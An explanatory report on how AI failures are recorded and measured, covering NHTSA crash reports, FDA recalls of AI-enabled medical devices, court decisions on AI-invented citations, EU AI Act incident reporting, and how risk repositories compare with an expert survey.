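In 2021 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports do not include the distance driven, so they are not enough to compare companies' crash rates. If two companies each report 30 crashes, one over 10 million miles and the other over 100 million, the first company's cars crash ten times as often per mile. Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates.

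The crash reports also depend on what a company can detect. A car that sends data to its manufacturer after every impact will produce more reports than one whose manufacturer hears about crashes only from customers. A reported crash may not be the software's fault, since another driver may have hit a stationary robotaxi. Still, crash reports come closer than the other two records to supporting an estimate of the failure rate, because serious crashes are hard to hide and distance driven is a sensible measure of use.

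#### Recalls of medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 were for delayed or lost functions. About 43 percent of all the events happened within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route.

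The 6.3 percent figure is a share of products, not of diagnoses. It also somewhat underestimates a device's long-term chance of recall, because many of the devices were new. Allowing for time on the market, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 8 percent of devices are recalled within five years.

Nearly all the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which does not require a new trial on patients and lets a company show instead that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). If the link is causal, testing before sale would prevent some of these recalls. But companies that skip clinical studies may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they write their software.

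A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes both no difference and a large one. The two studies are therefore compatible, and it remains likely, but not established, that missing evidence leads to recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the earlier study.

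Recalls measure AI failures only loosely. An AI-enabled device may be a whole scanner, so a recall may not involve its AI. The 182 events include 14 for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. Recall counts also miss some failures. A company can fix a fault with an ordinary software update, which the 2025 study does not count unless the company labelled it a recall. A detector that misses more melanomas each year will not be recalled until someone compares its results with later diagnoses.

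#### Invented citations in court

The best-known record of AI fabrications in court cases is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation of a case that does not exist. It leaves out most allegations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total is not comparable with Charlotin's.

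Charlotin's list held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 the list had passed 2,000 decisions, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves.

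Courts issued more of these decisions in under eleven months of 2026 than in all the years before. Over the same period, the best models made fewer false statements on factual tests. Greater use of AI probably explains part of the increase. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of law students in summer jobs at law firms used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to check. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so nobody can calculate from the list how often such filings go wrong.

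In direct tests, legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those rates apply to the tools' answers, not to what lawyers file after reading them, and the tools have since changed.

An invented case is unusually easy to catch because anyone can look it up and find nothing. Hicks notes that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. A brief that cites five real cases but omits the one that would have won is a capability failure, but a judge is unlikely to write a decision about it.

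### What the AI Act requires after a sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report an incident to a national authority only if it is serious.

An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

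- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure.

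Many failures fall below the threshold or outside the article altogether.

| Failure | Must the provider report it under Article 73? |
|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes, if this breaches EU equality law |
| A hiring program gives two different answers to the same application | Probably not, unless the result is discriminatory |
| A program that controls a water supply fails, but a backup takes over | No, because nobody was harmed |
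| The melanoma detector misses a cancer and the patient dies | No, because medical-device law has its own reporting rules |
| The refund agent underpays 60 customers by €20 each | No, because the agent is not high-risk |

For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids two reports about the same death, but an authority that looked only at AI Act reports would see almost none of the harm done by wrong diagnoses.

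The water-supply example illustrates a wider gap in reporting. Article 73 does not require anyone to report near misses, so the authority may never hear of them. It also does not learn about inconsistency or a slow decline in accuracy until they cause serious harm. But if the threshold were low enough to cover every wrong answer, a few officials would receive millions of reports, most of them about errors that staff had already corrected.

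The provider should notice these smaller failures through its monitoring under Article 72. In principle, that monitoring could produce better estimates of failure rates than any public database, because a provider may know both how many errors occurred and how often customers used the system. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 does not prescribe a method of analysis. The melanoma detector's provider would learn about the cancers its product missed only if clinics sent back later diagnoses.

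Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report theirs to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the authorities nor the Office has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. Outsiders will therefore see little of this evidence, and researchers may still depend on news stories after the reporting rules take effect.

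### Do researchers and regulators look at the same failures?

Failures of capability and robustness are prominent in lists of AI risks. In the 2025 edition of the MIT repository, which Slattery and colleagues compiled from 65 documents, these failures make up 9 percent of the 1,612 listed risks, more than any other subcategory. They appear in 56 percent of the documents, slightly less often than discrimination (63 percent), privacy (59 percent), and cyberattacks and weapons (57 percent).

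The share of documents is more informative than the 9 percent, which depends on how each document divides up its risks. A document that lists hallucination, poor generalisation and sensitivity to wording separately adds three risks to the count, while one that groups them as "unreliability" adds one. A newer version of the repository, from December 2025, has over 1,700 risks, but the announcement doesn't give an updated share for this category.

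Governance documents seem to have a similar focus. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and proposals. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) announced an updated analysis, with the MIT researchers, of more than 1,000 AGORA documents. Lack of capability or robustness was among the five most covered subcategories, along with security vulnerabilities, governance failure, privacy and lack of transparency.

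From these two results one might infer that researchers and regulators agree on what matters. There are several reasons to doubt it.

AGORA does not represent regulators in general, because most of its documents come from the United States and the analysed set consists mainly of government proposals, many of them federal bills. A bill that never passes shows what a legislator wanted to mention, but no company has to obey it. The set therefore provides little information about Europe or China, where the binding rules are.

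The language model that coded the documents also tended to overcount coverage, particularly in texts with a lot of governance language. Suppose 300 of 1,000 documents discuss unreliable AI, and the model flags 95 percent of them but also flags 20 percent of the rest. It would flag 425 documents, about a third of them wrongly. The error could change the ranking as well as the total, because many laws use general phrases such as "safe and reliable AI" without otherwise addressing the subject.

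The researchers chose their model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, and a systematic validation was still under way after the update. In the pilot of about 950 documents, CSET listed governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency as the three most covered subcategories. Unreliability was not among them. It is plausibly in the top five, but its exact rank is uncertain.

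The two collections also do not fully separate researchers from regulators. The MIT repository includes reports from governments and companies, and its December 2025 update added a British government paper on advanced AI, so part of the apparent agreement is between different groups of officials.

The most serious objection is that a document can mention a topic without requiring anyone to measure anything. A law that tells agencies to use "accurate and reliable" AI counts as covering the topic, even if it requires no tests. The FDA's rules for retinal software, which prescribe metrics, confidence intervals and tests with different cameras, might get the same score as that law in such an analysis. To find out whether regulators share researchers' concern, someone would have to count the documents that name a metric, set a threshold or specify how many cases to test, which the AGORA analysis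 does not do.

Attention can also be compared with what experts fear most. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 subcategories over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. For the years to 2030, they gave the highest expected severity to these five:

- dangerous capabilities
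- competition between developers
- cyberattacks and weapons
- concentration of power
- false information

Lack of capability or robustness was not in the top five, nor was it among the five risks that experts most often chose when asked for their three greatest concerns. Experts who expect the worst harm from AI thus worry more about systems that can do too much than about those that can do too little, but the risk lists contain more entries about unreliability than about any other subcategory.

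Both views can be reasonable, because a common failure isn't necessarily catastrophic. The top of the survey's scale was more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, far beyond the harm from a missed melanoma or a wrong refund. The categories also overlap, so an expert might have counted an invented drug dose as false information, which was in the top five.

The experts may also overstate the worst cases. They volunteered for a survey about AI risk and rated severity only in their own fields, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The ranking is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how much harm each kind of failure will cause. The survey did not cover which failures are easiest to prevent.
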